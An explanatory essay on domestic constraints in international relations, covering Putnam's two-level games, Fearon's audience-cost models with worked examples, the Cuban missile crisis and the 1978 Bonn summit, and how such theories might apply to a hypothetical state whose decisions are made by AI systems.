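# Domestic audience costs, two-level games and AI-run states

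## How publics constrain states and what an AI-directed state would be

In the study of international relations, domestic constraints are the limits that people inside a country place on what their government can threaten, promise and fight for abroad. Voters can remove a president who bluffed, and a legislature can reject a treaty. One body of theory treats diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and must also win acceptance at home. Another concerns audience costs, the domestic political damage a leader suffers for making a threat or promise in public and then not carrying it out. Researchers also study why democracies rarely or never fight wars against each other. Much of this work assumes that somebody at home can hold a leader to account, and it is unclear how much of it would still apply if AI systems directed a state and its public lost that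 power.

The Cuban missile crisis shows the ordinary case. On 22 October 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced on television and radio that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. In his *Cuban Missile Crisis Address* (1962), he greeted "my fellow citizens" and warned them of months of sacrifice. He also called on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, by name to withdraw the weapons. He announced a naval quarantine that would turn back any ship carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, and said the United States would retaliate fully against the Soviet Union if a missile were launched from the island against any country in the hemisphere. He said the United States could not accept the missiles "if our courage and our commitments are ever to be trusted again".

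About an hour before Kennedy's broadcast, Secretary of State Dean Rusk handed the text of the speech to the Soviet ambassador, as Dobrynin reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962). Rusk also delivered a personal message, *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, in which Kennedy (1962) wrote that his greatest concern in their dealings had been that the Soviet government might misread American "will and determination". He reminded Khrushchev that he had already warned about Cuba in public and that Congress had passed a resolution in support. *Chairman Khrushchev's Letter to President Kennedy, October 23, 1962* confirms that Khrushchev had read both the letter and the speech. This exchange does not settle whether anyone in Moscow considered what Americans might do to a president who backed down, a question that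 requires archival evidence.

Kennedy was already under pressure from his own public warning to the Soviets in September against putting such missiles in Cuba. On 16 October he taped a meeting with his advisers in which he wished he had said "that we don't care", according to the University of Virginia Press transcript, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. He reasoned that doing nothing would increase the risks because he had said that the United States would not allow the missiles. He did not say whether he meant risks at home or abroad. Edwin Martin, the assistant secretary for Latin America, was more explicit. He said that once the president made a public statement, he would have to act immediately or there would be some kind of trouble (the word is unclear on the tape) "in this country". Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara thought that the missiles did not change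 the strategic balance, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that they changed it substantially. If McNamara was right, a good part of what the United States stood to lose in October was at risk because of Kennedy's September warning.

### Four channels of constraint

A public can refuse to ratify an agreement, either directly or through a legislature. An American president may sign a treaty, but two-thirds of the Senate must consent to it. In 1919 and 1920 the Senate voted down the Treaty of Versailles, which President Woodrow Wilson had negotiated in person. Ratification in this sense need not involve a formal vote. A deal can also fail because it needs funding or the cooperation of a powerful industry and does not get it. Foreign governments therefore have to consider what a leader can deliver as well as what that leader wants. Robert Putnam built his theory of two-level games on this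 domestic constraint.

Publics can also punish leaders for breaking their word. The political scientist James Fearon built a formal model of crises around this idea in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Leaders in the model choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate, and the audience costs of backing down grow as the public confrontation goes on. A leader may want this constraint, because a rival is more likely to believe a threat that the leader would be punished for abandoning. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states can.

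Both depend on the public knowing what its government has agreed to. In his introduction to a reprint of Kennedy's speech, *Radio and Television Report to the American People* (1962), David Krugler notes that the United States ended the crisis partly by secretly promising to remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey. Americans could neither reject that concession nor punish Kennedy for it.

Leaders can also be punished for the war itself. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, mentions an old explanation that wars happen because the leaders who order them enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs. He sets it aside to study other causes, but adds that he thinks it very important in practice. A leader who expects to lose office over a failed war expects to bear some of the costs too. Fellow officers, not voters, forced General Leopoldo Galtieri out of the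 Argentine presidency within days of his forces' surrender in the Falkland Islands in June 1982.

The public can punish a leader for backing down and also for fighting, and these pressures can push in opposite directions. Americans who would have blamed Kennedy if the missiles had stayed in Cuba would also have blamed him for a war. A state that no longer answered to a public would therefore lose one reason to carry out its threats and one reason to avoid war. The case of an AI-directed state is hard in large part because definitions can't settle which loss matters more.

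Finally, wars need soldiers, labour and taxes, and a population can withhold them. Even where nobody votes, people can desert, strike or evade taxes, and in democracies the need for their support limits policy long before any crisis. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts that after 1945 the American public would not support a military on the scale of the Second World War, although Washington wanted to deter very large Soviet and Chinese armies. The Eisenhower administration accepted that limit and in 1954 announced "massive retaliation", a threat of general nuclear war in answer to even minor aggression against allies. Critics at the time doubted that any president would carry it out. On the 1962 tape, McNamara described a related constraint. Invading Cuba would take between 90,000 and more than 150,000 men, and the accompanying mobilisation would exceed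 what Congress had authorised and require the president to declare a national emergency. AI might affect this channel more directly than the other three, if machines could do the fighting and the work.

### Why a bare assertion of resolve proves nothing

Kennedy's worry that Moscow would misjudge American determination reflects a standard problem in the theory of war. Resolve is how willing a state is to fight over an issue rather than concede it. Rivals can photograph a state's missiles and count its ships, but its resolve is private information, which the state knows and they cannot check.

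Fearon asks why this should ever lead to war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to war, and they have every reason to find it. In his model, control of a disputed territory is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that state A holds all of it. A seizes a share *x*, and state B either accepts this or goes to war to reverse it. A would win the war with probability *p*, and B's losses from the fighting itself would equal *c* on the same scale. Accepting leaves B with 1 − *x*, and fighting leaves it with 1 − *p* − *c* on average, so B accepts any seizure up to *p* + *c*.

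Suppose, for illustration, that the two sides are evenly matched, so *p* is 0.5. If B is irresolute, with a cost of fighting of 0.20, A can take up to 0.70 without a war. If B is resolute, with a cost of only 0.05, A can take up to 0.55. A thinks the two types are equally likely. It can safely take 0.55. If it takes 0.70 instead, it has an even chance of keeping that share or ending up in a war, which is worth 0.45 to A if fighting also costs it 0.05. The average is 0.575, which is more than 0.55, so a rational A takes 0.70 and accepts a 50% chance of a war that neither side wanted.

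B cannot convince A that it is resolute just by saying so. An irresolute B would make the same claim as a resolute one, because if A believed it, A would demand only 0.55 of the territory and B would keep 0.45 instead of 0.30. A therefore learns nothing from the claim, and the risk of war stays the same. Fearon proves more generally that if an announcement has no effect on either side's payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B says (leaving aside equilibria in which A picks its demands at random).

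His historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true but made little impression in Berlin, where the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The example is imperfect, because an important school of historians holds that German leaders wanted the war. But it shows how easily a government can discount a sincere warning when a bluff would have sounded the same.

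A signal is credible only if a less resolute state would hesitate to copy it. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways to send such a signal. Tying hands means doing something that brings a penalty only if the state later backs down, such as making a public threat when an audience at home will punish a retreat. Sinking costs means doing something that the state pays for at once, whatever happens later, such as mobilising troops. Kennedy did both: he threatened retaliation on television, and he reinforced the base at Guantánamo and put more units on alert. Neither method makes a crisis safe. Fearon points out in the 1995 article that an act that runs a real risk of war is informative precisely because an irresolute government would be afraid to take it.

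Reiter doubts that leaders tie their hands much. He argues that states avoid it because they want to keep a way out of the wrong war. Kennedy's speech contains evidence for both sides. He was blunt about what would follow a missile launch, but for the far more likely case that the Soviets merely went on building, he promised only that "further action will be justified".

Commitment is a different problem, and better information does not solve it. Two governments may each know exactly how resolute the other is and still fail to agree, because one of them will have a reason to break the deal later and no world government exists to enforce it. In the 1962 settlement, the Soviet Union gave up its missiles in exchange for an American promise to leave Fidel Castro's government alone, but it was unclear what would hold the United States to that promise once the missiles were gone. Convincing another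 state that you will not attack or exploit it is called reassurance, and it can be harder than making a threat believable.

How much the home audience helps with any of this depends on regime type, meaning who can remove a leader and how. Fearon notes that signalling through audience costs presupposes a leader who acts on behalf of someone else, and that it would not be available to a state with "a perfectly secure leadership". Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that autocrats can face a domestic audience too, which she defines as any group that is able and willing to act together against the leader, that disapproves of backing down, and whose power to punish is visible from abroad. Khrushchev had such an audience in his party colleagues, who removed him in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, and nearly all of whom kept their posts. Joseph Stalin and Saddam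 Hussein controlled the security services themselves and could find and destroy anyone who plotted against them. Theirs were personalist regimes, dictatorships in which no party, army or elite group can reliably punish or remove the leader.

### Degrees of AI direction

AI's role in decisions about war can vary widely, and the most limited role is advising. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes decision-support systems that give predictions or recommendations to leaders who still make the final choice, and notes that AI already contributes indirectly through intelligence analysis. Voters can punish a president for taking bad advice from a machine just as they can for taking it from a general. But accountability may start to weaken even here, because a government that relied on an opaque system may be unable to explain to its citizens why it went to war.

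Further along, AI makes the decision in substance and humans approve it as a formality. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States pledged to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024. Erskine and Miller think such pledges leave a gap, because people tend to defer to computer output, and in a fast crisis the officials who remain formally in the loop may end up "merely endorsing" results that they can neither understand nor check. Under such a pledge a human still signs the order, but an AI may have worked out what the order should be. In a democracy, the public can still remove the person who signed it.

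An AI-directed state is one in which AI systems in substance make the decisions on force and diplomacy, and whose public can no longer effectively punish, ratify or refuse those decisions. No such state exists, so any claim about one is a deduction from a model, an analogy with an existing kind of state, or a simulation result. Erskine and Miller expect AI to take a more direct part in decisions to go to war, but they call even that much more modest prospect speculative.

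In this definition, machines take over the decisions and the public loses its power to constrain the state. Either change could happen without the other. AI systems could run foreign policy under a parliament that can cut their budget or switch them off, and there have been many human rulers whom nobody could remove. If foreign governments doubted an AI-directed state's threats because no one at home could punish a bluff, the cause would be the loss of accountability, and Stalin's government would have had the same difficulty. Weeks's argument adds a complication, since a state might shut out its citizens but still let a party committee or a group of generals overrule the machines, and that group would be a small domestic audience.

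AI might have effects of its own, whether or not a public constrains the state. Erskine and Miller observe that governments interpret their rivals' actions by assuming that they reflect human deliberation, fear and habits of signalling. An AI system might not share those fears or recognise those signals, even in a country where voters kept all their power. To isolate the effect of AI, an AI-directed state should therefore be compared with a personalist dictatorship, where the public also has little power over decisions. A democracy would differ from it in both public constraint and the use of AI, so nobody could tell which explained a difference in behaviour.

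## Putnam's theory of two-level games

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, began with the 1978 economic summit at Bonn, where division at home helped diplomacy. The rich economies were still recovering from the first oil shock. The Carter administration wanted the United States, West Germany and Japan to act as "locomotives", stimulating their own economies so that everyone else's would grow too. The Germans and the Japanese replied that prudent managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, led the complaints about American oil imports and the falling dollar, while President Jimmy Carter's energy programme was deadlocked in Congress.

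All three leaders made concessions at Bonn. Schmidt agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output, and Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda of Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth. Carter promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980, which would make oil more expensive for Americans and encourage them to use less. The governments then carried out nearly the whole package.

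Putnam found that in each country a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it adopted alone, so the deal was more than a trade of unwelcome concessions. Officials in Schmidt's office, the economics ministry and the trade unions had privately favoured a stimulus since early 1978, while the finance ministry, the central bank and Schmidt's coalition partners opposed it. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers knew that he had "let himself be pushed" into something he wanted. In Japan the trade ministry and its business allies used American pressure against the powerful finance ministry. One finance official attributed the result 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics, while a trade official guessed fifty-fifty.

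Carter's economic officials wanted higher oil prices, but his political aides did not. American negotiators occasionally even asked their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. In April 1979 Carter chose to decontrol oil prices gradually, finishing in October 1981, after the next presidential election. Putnam argues that these policies required both foreign pressure and a domestic faction that supported them. He admits that it is hard to know what the three governments would have done without a summit.

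### Ratification and win-sets

Putnam calls the bargaining between governments Level I, and the discussions inside each country about whether to accept the result Level II. Ratification happens at Level II, with or without a formal vote, and does not require democracy. The Japanese military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty in 1930, and an autocrat who answers to a party committee, as Khrushchev did, also has a Level II.

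People at home can only accept or reject an agreement, because any amendment reopens the talks with the other country. They therefore compare it with having no agreement, and may ratify a deal they dislike. Ratification often doesn't require a vote. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured trading arms for hostages in the 1980s, but the negotiations collapsed as soon as the public learned of them.

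A country's win-set is all the international agreements that would win acceptance at home. Suppose that countries A and B are negotiating over a number from 0 to 100, which A wants high and B wants low. A's public will ratify 30 or more, and B's public will ratify 70 or less. Any deal from 30 to 70 can pass in both countries, and if the leaders split that range evenly, they settle on 50. (The even split is only for illustration.)

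Now suppose A starts to require a larger majority for ratification, which raises the lowest number that can pass there to 60. Only deals from 60 to 70 remain, with a midpoint of 65. A's leader has gained 15 points just by being unable to accept less. If A's minimum then rises to 75, no number satisfies both publics and the talks fail, though both leaders might gladly have signed at 65.

A would not normally know B's exact limit, so even a useful constraint risks preventing a deal. Suppose B's maximum is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90, and having no deal is as bad for A as a deal at 20. If A's minimum is 30, A always gets a deal and averages 50. If it is 60, a quarter of negotiations fail, but the successful ones average 67.5, and A's overall average rises to about 56. If it is 75, five in eight fail and the overall average drops to 42.

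The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Reiter credits with the idea of tying hands, had already described this advantage in 1960, when he wrote that a negotiator's power often rests on a "manifest inability to make concessions". American diplomats used this argument in the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, when the secretary of state warned several times that at least 67 senators would have to find the treaty acceptable. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, which Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed, the weak Italian government said it could lose an election unless it got something. The British negotiator recalled that this argument almost always worked.

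The other side must be able to see that the inability is real. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called lamenting one's domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation", and a complaint that everybody makes proves as little as a bare assertion of resolve. The Panamanians could read the two-thirds rule in the American constitution. Diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship have nothing similar to point to, so Putnam expects a state less constrained by its own society to bargain from a weaker position abroad. Likewise, A would lose the floor that won it 65 if its public disappeared.

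### Promises that a leader cannot keep

A small win-set also makes a leader's promises less dependable. Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking an agreement. In voluntary defection, a government reneges because it gains by doing so. This is the commitment problem raised by the American promise to leave Castro alone. In involuntary defection, the leader wants to keep the agreement but cannot get it ratified or carried out at home. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a customs rule that raised the duty on certain imports, but Congress refused to approve this. Similarly, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato of Japan could not keep a promise on textiles that he had made to President Nixon.

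At Bonn the negotiators worried mainly about involuntary defection. The Germans and Japanese enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices. If governments cheated whenever they could, he would have kept the gains and done nothing, yet hardly anyone in his administration dismissed the pledge as irrelevant. Schmidt doubted whether Carter could deliver. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Bonn before the summit, and later discussed his political problems with Schmidt in a long private talk. He persuaded Schmidt that immediate decontrol was politically impossible but decontrol by 1981 was not.

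That was close to the ideal position for a negotiator, in which the other side believes that the deal on the table will certainly pass and that one slightly more generous to them probably would not. That impression is hard to create honestly and easy to abuse. A leader who has changed course can blame parliament, and foreigners may be unable to tell whether parliament was really the obstacle. The other government can also pretend to doubt that a deal will pass, to extract a better offer.

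### What makes a win-set large or small

Putnam argues that the size of a win-set depends on the preferences and coalitions of people at home, the country's institutions, and the negotiators' strategies.

People's preferences about a deal depend partly on what they would lose without one. Those who can easily do without a deal will accept fewer deals, so Putnam expects a large, self-sufficient country like the United States to sign fewer agreements and bargain harder. What people disagree about also matters. When a government negotiates arms cuts with a rival, few citizens complain that the rival is giving up too many weapons. They disagree mostly about how much risk of deadlock to accept, and hawks make agreement harder.

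Division among voters who want different things can make an international agreement easier to reach. Suppose 45% of voters prefer agreement X, then no agreement, then agreement Y. Another 45% prefer Y, then no agreement, then X. The last 10% like Y best, X second and no agreement least. Either agreement would beat no agreement by 55% to 45%, so the leader can sign whichever the other country prefers. If the first group grows to 90% and the last stays at 10%, only X can pass, so the more united country has the smaller win-set.

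Leaders can also link issues. Most Americans might have opposed higher oil prices, but some opponents would have accepted them in return for more jobs in export industries. American politicians could not arrange that deal among themselves, because the jobs depended on growth abroad. By negotiating in Bonn, Carter could offer it to voters.

Who takes part can also change. Publicity tends to draw in people who worry less about what happens if talks fail, which is one reason diplomats like secrecy. Kennedy's secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey never reached the American Level II. Woodrow Wilson took the opposite approach in 1919 and toured the country to rally the public behind the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it.

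Domestic institutions also affect how many agreements are acceptable. A two-thirds rule almost always leaves fewer than a simple majority does, while strong party discipline leaves more because a leader can count on the votes. After the fiasco over the American Selling Price, Congress passed a trade act in 1974 that guaranteed new trade agreements a straight vote for or against. The act also set up committees in which industry representatives dealt directly with the negotiators and so saw what they would have to give up to get their demands met.

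Finally, negotiators can try to win support with side payments, which are benefits offered to gain votes for an agreement. The Carter White House, for example, promised wavering senators public works projects in return for supporting the Panama Canal treaties. Foreign governments can make side payments too. The effect of a side payment depends on who receives it. A trade concession worth little to the country as a whole may win over a swing voter, while a larger one is wasted on a congressman who already favours free trade. Each negotiator therefore has some interest in making the other popular at home.

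A negotiator has mixed motives about the size of his own win-set. Denouncing the other country's unfair trading practices rallies the public and makes a firm position believable, but that public may later refuse a compromise.

Leaders also have their own preferences, and can refuse a deal that the country would accept. According to Putnam, perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Versailles treaty with some reservations, and Britain and France could have accepted those reservations too. Wilson told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." The Senate rejected the treaty, but on this account Wilson had blocked the version that could have passed.

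### When foreign pressure changes opinion at home

Putnam thinks that foreigners can also change domestic opinion, an effect he calls reverberation. One German who was late to support the 1978 stimulus explained that even the Bank for International Settlements, the cautious organisation of central bankers in Basel, had come to back it. Dieter Hiss, a German official who helped prepare the summit, later wrote that such meetings change policy only to the extent that they influence public opinion and political groups. He thought a small shift was often enough to turn a strong minority into a majority.

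Pressure can also cause a backlash. Putnam suspects this is rarer, partly because governments avoid pressing in public when they expect to be resented for it. He expects persuasion to work best between countries with close relations, and more often on economic questions than military ones. These conditions were present at Bonn but would be absent in a crisis between armed rivals.

Reverberation makes the theory harder to apply. When the bargaining changes opinion at home, a researcher cannot work out each win-set first and then study the bargaining, but has to analyse the two levels together.

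### How researchers have tested the theory

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam 1993) collects eleven case studies. Four concern security, including the Camp David talks and the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The rest range from the failed World Economic Conference of 1933 to American human rights policy in Argentina and Guatemala. Case studies suit a theory about private bargaining because a researcher can trace who wanted what and who gave way. But these eleven are poor evidence of how often domestic politics decides the outcome, because they are not a random sample.

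Helen Milner, who wrote the chapter on Anglo-American oil and aviation talks in the 1940s, later helped turn the theory into a formal model. Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, studied trade agreements under divided government, where the executive and the legislature want different things. In the version without elections, an executive can use a hawkish legislature to extract concessions from abroad, but only if the legislature is not too hawkish. With an election coming, the executive cannot be sure what the legislature will want. Deeper division then makes failed ratification more likely and weakens the executive's influence over the foreign country, contrary to Schelling's claim.

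Usually both governments face domestic constraints. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, found that a tightly constrained negotiator still does better against one whose constraint is low or medium. But when the two sides don't know enough about each other, the result can be the opposite of Schelling's prediction. The two sides may also delay so long that both end up worse off than if neither had been constrained. Macartan Humphreys adds that dissent within a negotiator's own side helps on questions where the two negotiators disagree, while unity helps where they agree.

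Formal ratification is rare, so *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models voters who constrain leaders through elections instead. If these voters choose candidates based on how they expect them to act in future, a hawkish leader may reject a deal that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, hawks accept worse terms than doves would. Taken together, the models imply that Schelling's advantage holds only under fairly narrow conditions.

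The Treaty of Amsterdam, which revised the European Union's founding treaties in the late 1990s, is a good test because fifteen states negotiated one text and then each had to ratify it. Hug and Koenig (2002) report that governments dropped about half the issues in the original draft to reach a consensus, and that ratification constraints help explain what remained. Koenig and Slapin (2004) found that states with a hawkish parliament and moderate divisions tended to do best in those negotiations, while highly divided governments did poorly. That fits Milner and Rosendorff's result, though a single treaty is a small sample. Researchers disagree about whether domestic constraints help a government much in negotiating ordinary EU legislation.

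*Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* describes the same advantage in the farm talks of 1986 to 1993. It attributes the Europeans' frequent successes against the United States to the institutions that constrained European negotiators.

Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) provide many more cases. *International negotiations in the shadow of national elections* found that the IMF demanded less strict labour market reforms from governments that negotiated within six months before a democratic election. Strong unions also seem to help borrowers. *International negotiations and domestic politics*, which covers IMF programmes from 1980 to 2000, found that democracies with stronger labour received less intrusive loan conditions on labour. Both results fit the idea that lenders fear involuntary defection. But governments have some choice over when to ask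 for a loan, and a government that needs money just before an election may be unusual in other ways that affect its terms.

Most of this evidence comes from treaties, trade and loans, where failure often leaves things as they are. In a military crisis, failure may mean war. The theory implies that if people at home dread war, they will accept more agreements, and their leader will have less of an excuse for standing firm. Foreign governments also have to understand the leader's domestic constraint before they will yield to it. Putnam cites a study of international crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found that decision-makers only occasionally tried to assess the other side's internal politics, and "did pretty miserably" when they tried.

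### Whether the framework predicts anything

A standing objection to the theory of two-level games is that it is better at classifying negotiations than at predicting them. A small win-set can get a negotiator better terms or make the talks fail. Division at home can block a deal or make one possible, and foreign pressure can persuade people or offend them. An analyst can therefore describe almost any outcome afterwards in Putnam's vocabulary. His comment on the Falklands has this weakness. He writes that war became "virtually inevitable" once it was clear that the British and Argentine win-sets did not overlap, but much of the evidence for this is that the two governments kept rejecting agreements.

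Putnam conceded part of this in advance. "Metaphors are not theories," he wrote, though he took comfort in the philosopher Max Black's suggestion that every science may have to begin with metaphor and end with algebra. He also said a testable version would need an underlying theory of domestic politics, and left open whether that should be Marxism, interest-group pluralism or something else. He proposed one test, which was whether governments aim their concessions and trade retaliation at undecided groups inside the other country. If they do, that favours his approach over theories that treat each state as a single actor.

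Later work answers much of the objection. Milner and Rosendorff, and then Tarar, specified when a constraint should help a negotiator and when it should hurt. Before the talks start, researchers can measure a parliament's position and the majority that ratification requires, so the outcome can prove their predictions wrong. Issue linkage and reverberation, which Putnam used to explain Bonn, are much harder to test this way. His evidence for them is largely what the participants said about their own and each other's motives, and Schmidt, at least, had been hiding his from most of the other participants.

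## Fearon's theory of audience costs

Putnam's negotiators mostly arrive with existing constraints, such as the two-thirds rule in the United States Senate. In Fearon's 1994 model, leaders create a constraint during the crisis by confronting a rival in front of their own public. The model is a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up.

Two states, North and South, want the same prize and cannot divide it. Each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader escalates by staying in the dispute and raising the stakes, for example by making another public demand or sending more troops to the border. The crisis ends as soon as someone attacks or backs down. An attack means war, which leaves both leaders worse off than if they had never entered the dispute. A leader who backs down gives up the prize and also pays the audience cost. *Audience Costs and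 Reputation in Crisis Bargaining* (Özyurt 2014) restates the simplest version in detail. In that version, the audience cost starts at zero and grows at a constant rate for as long as the confrontation lasts, while the loss from giving up the prize stays the same.

Fearon assumes that the audience cost grows. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, note that he appeals to a historical norm that people at home punish a leader more for conceding after deploying troops than for conceding outright.

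Suppose that war would cost North's leader 5 points, and that North's audience cost rises by 1 point a day. Until day 5 the leader would rather back down than fight. After day 5 backing down costs more than war, so the leader is locked in and will fight if South doesn't give way. War would also cost South's leader 5 points, but South's audience cost rises by only half a point a day, so South does not reach lock-in until day 10.

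If both leaders know all these numbers, there will be no crisis. On day 5 South would see that North was never going to retreat, and would back down and lose 2.5 rather than fight and lose 5. South can work this out on day 0, when it can still back down without penalty, so it gives up the prize immediately.

### What each side learns from waiting

In the full model each leader knows their own cost of war but not the other's. Suppose the prize is worth 5 to each side, and each thinks the other's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. North's audience cost still rises by 1 a day and South's by half a point. With these illustrative numbers, the model gives a deadline on day 10. By then every leader who would rather retreat than fight has retreated. In North that means anyone whose cost of war is above 10, and in South anyone whose cost is above 5. The rest, half of the leaders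 North might have and a quarter of those South might have, never back down.

The longer a leader stays in the crisis, the more likely it is that they will fight, because leaders with a high cost of war keep dropping out. At the start, South thinks there is a 50% chance that North's leader will never back down. After five days without a retreat, South puts the chance at 75%, and on day 10 at 100%. If neither leader has backed down by then, each knows that the other will fight, and there is a war.

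North gets the prize in about 64% of these crises and South in about 23%, and 12.5% end in war. A quarter of the time South gives up at the start. The two countries differ only in that North's audience costs rise faster, so North's whole advantage comes from its public. Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Visible differences in military strength have no direct effect once a crisis begins, because both governments took them into account when deciding to enter it.

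Özyurt shows that this advantage depends on why leaders are stubborn. Fearon's stubborn leaders hold out because they would rather fight than back down. Özyurt adds leaders who will never back down for other reasons, such as a conviction that the country would reject any retreat. With such leaders in the model, a steep audience cost can put a state at a disadvantage. If North has the steep audience cost, waiting hurts it more, so it will keep waiting only if South is quite likely to quit soon. South's ordinary leaders must therefore quit at a faster rate, and if South's leader hasn't quit, he soon starts to look like one of the stubborn ones.

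The steeper cost helps only if *v*/*w* is greater than *z*/(1 − *z*), where *v* is the value of the prize, *w* is the cost of war and *z* is the initial chance that a leader is stubborn. If war costs 5 and the prize is worth 10, a steep cost is an advantage as long as *z* is below two-thirds. If the prize is worth only 1, *z* must be below one-sixth. In Özyurt's model, a cost of backing down that is higher from the start always helps, and only a cost that rises faster can hurt.

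### The conjecture about democracies

Fearon conjectures that democracies generate larger audience costs than autocracies because people at home can punish their leaders more easily. Voters can do so at the next election, while removing a dictator may take a coup. This conjecture is separate from his model, which does not refer to democracy. If it is right, democracies should back down less often than autocracies and make fewer half-serious threats to see how the other side reacts. Fearon suggested that their clearer signals might ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which each state's preparations to defend itself look to others like preparations to attack.

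Snyder and Borghard point out that the theory also predicts a higher risk of war between a democracy and an autocracy, because the democracy has a stronger incentive to escalate. Crises between two democracies should go through fewer steps, but the example above suggests that shorter crises need not be safer. If audience costs rose twice as fast in both North and South, the deadline would come on day 5 instead of day 10. The chance of war would still be 12.5%, because leaders on both sides would also reach lock-in twice as fast.

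Fearon's conjecture that democracies generate higher audience costs is open to doubt. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu 2008) cites Joanne Gowa's point that voters may be more likely to punish a leader, but autocrats who fall can face prison or death. For example, a 50% chance of losing an office worth 10 and a 5% chance of losing a life worth 100 both give an expected loss of 5. Weeks's argument that some autocrats face effective audiences further weakens the link between democracy and audience costs.

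### Why a believable threat is also a dangerous one

Suppose a leader is in a dispute over a prize worth 10, and would get −5 from war and 0 from a quiet retreat. If the rival resists, the leader will retreat. A rival who knows that will resist, so the leader gets nothing and there is no war.

Now suppose the leader makes a public threat, after which retreating would be worth −7. War is still worth −5, so it is now the better choice. The threat is believable only because the leader has made retreat worse than war. The army is no stronger than before, and the prize is no more valuable.

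Suppose 60% of possible rivals would yield to a leader who was certain to fight, and the other 40% would fight anyway. The leader now gains 10 six times out of ten and loses 5 in a war the other four, for an average of 4. That is better than 0, so a rational leader makes the threat, and the risk of war rises from zero to 40%. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, estimated that audience costs can become large enough for a president to prefer a war the country will not win to a retreat.

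The threat created this leader's resolve, but a threat can also reveal resolve that already existed. Another leader, whose war cost is 9, would still back down and accept the audience cost of 7. That leader gains from making the threat only if the rival yields at least 41% of the time, while the leader with a war cost of 5 needs only 33%. If the probability of yielding is between those figures, only the more resolute leader would make the threat, so the rival can infer resolve from it. With no audience at home, either leader would make the threat given any chance of success, and the rival would learn nothing from it.

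Tarar and Leventoğlu argue that audience costs work mostly through lock-in, rather than signalling, when the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. The territorial dispute between A and B shows why. A demanded 0.70, which an irresolute B would accept but a resolute B, needing at least 0.45, would fight. Suppose that both kinds of B first swear in public to keep at least 0.40, and that the audience costs of accepting less are so high that either would rather fight. A still cannot tell which B it faces. But the most it can now take from an irresolute B is 0.60, so the gamble is worth 0.525 on average, down from 0.575. A now does better with the safe demand of 0.55, and there is no war.

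To prove its resolve, a resolute B would have to commit itself to a share that an irresolute B would not dare to copy. That share is more than 0.55, and A would fight rather than concede it, so proving resolve leads to war anyway. Liu (2021) has a related result for mediation in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*. If a mediator could guarantee peace, all leaders would make whatever claim brought the best terms, and audience costs would not make them more honest.

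### Tying hands compared with sinking costs

In the 1997 article, Fearon compared what leaders gain from tying their hands and from sinking costs. In his model, leaders never bluff, meaning they never send either kind of signal and then fail to respond when a rival challenges them. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

The same dispute shows how both results can hold. Suppose the leader is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. War is worth 2 to a resolute leader, which is better than retreating, and −5 to an irresolute one. As before, 60% of rivals would yield to a leader certain to fight.

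If mobilisation is the only signal, it has to be expensive enough to deter an irresolute leader from copying it. An irresolute leader who copied it would win the prize, worth 10, six times out of ten and quietly retreat otherwise, for an average of 6. A resolute leader therefore has to spend about 6 on mobilisation to be convincing. The resolute leader averages 6.8 before that expense (a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 2), so only 0.8 is left. The irresolute leader stays out and gets 0. War happens in 20% of cases, when a resolute leader meets a rival who fights anyway.

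If a public threat carries an audience cost of 7, the resolute leader keeps the whole 6.8, because that leader never backs down and so never incurs the cost. The irresolute leader also makes the threat and averages 4. That leader would now fight rather than back down, so the threat isn't a bluff. Both leaders do better than with mobilisation, but the risk of war doubles to 40%. If leaders can choose how large a threat to make, one whose cost of war is 9 doesn't need to bluff either, and can make a threat with an audience cost of 10.

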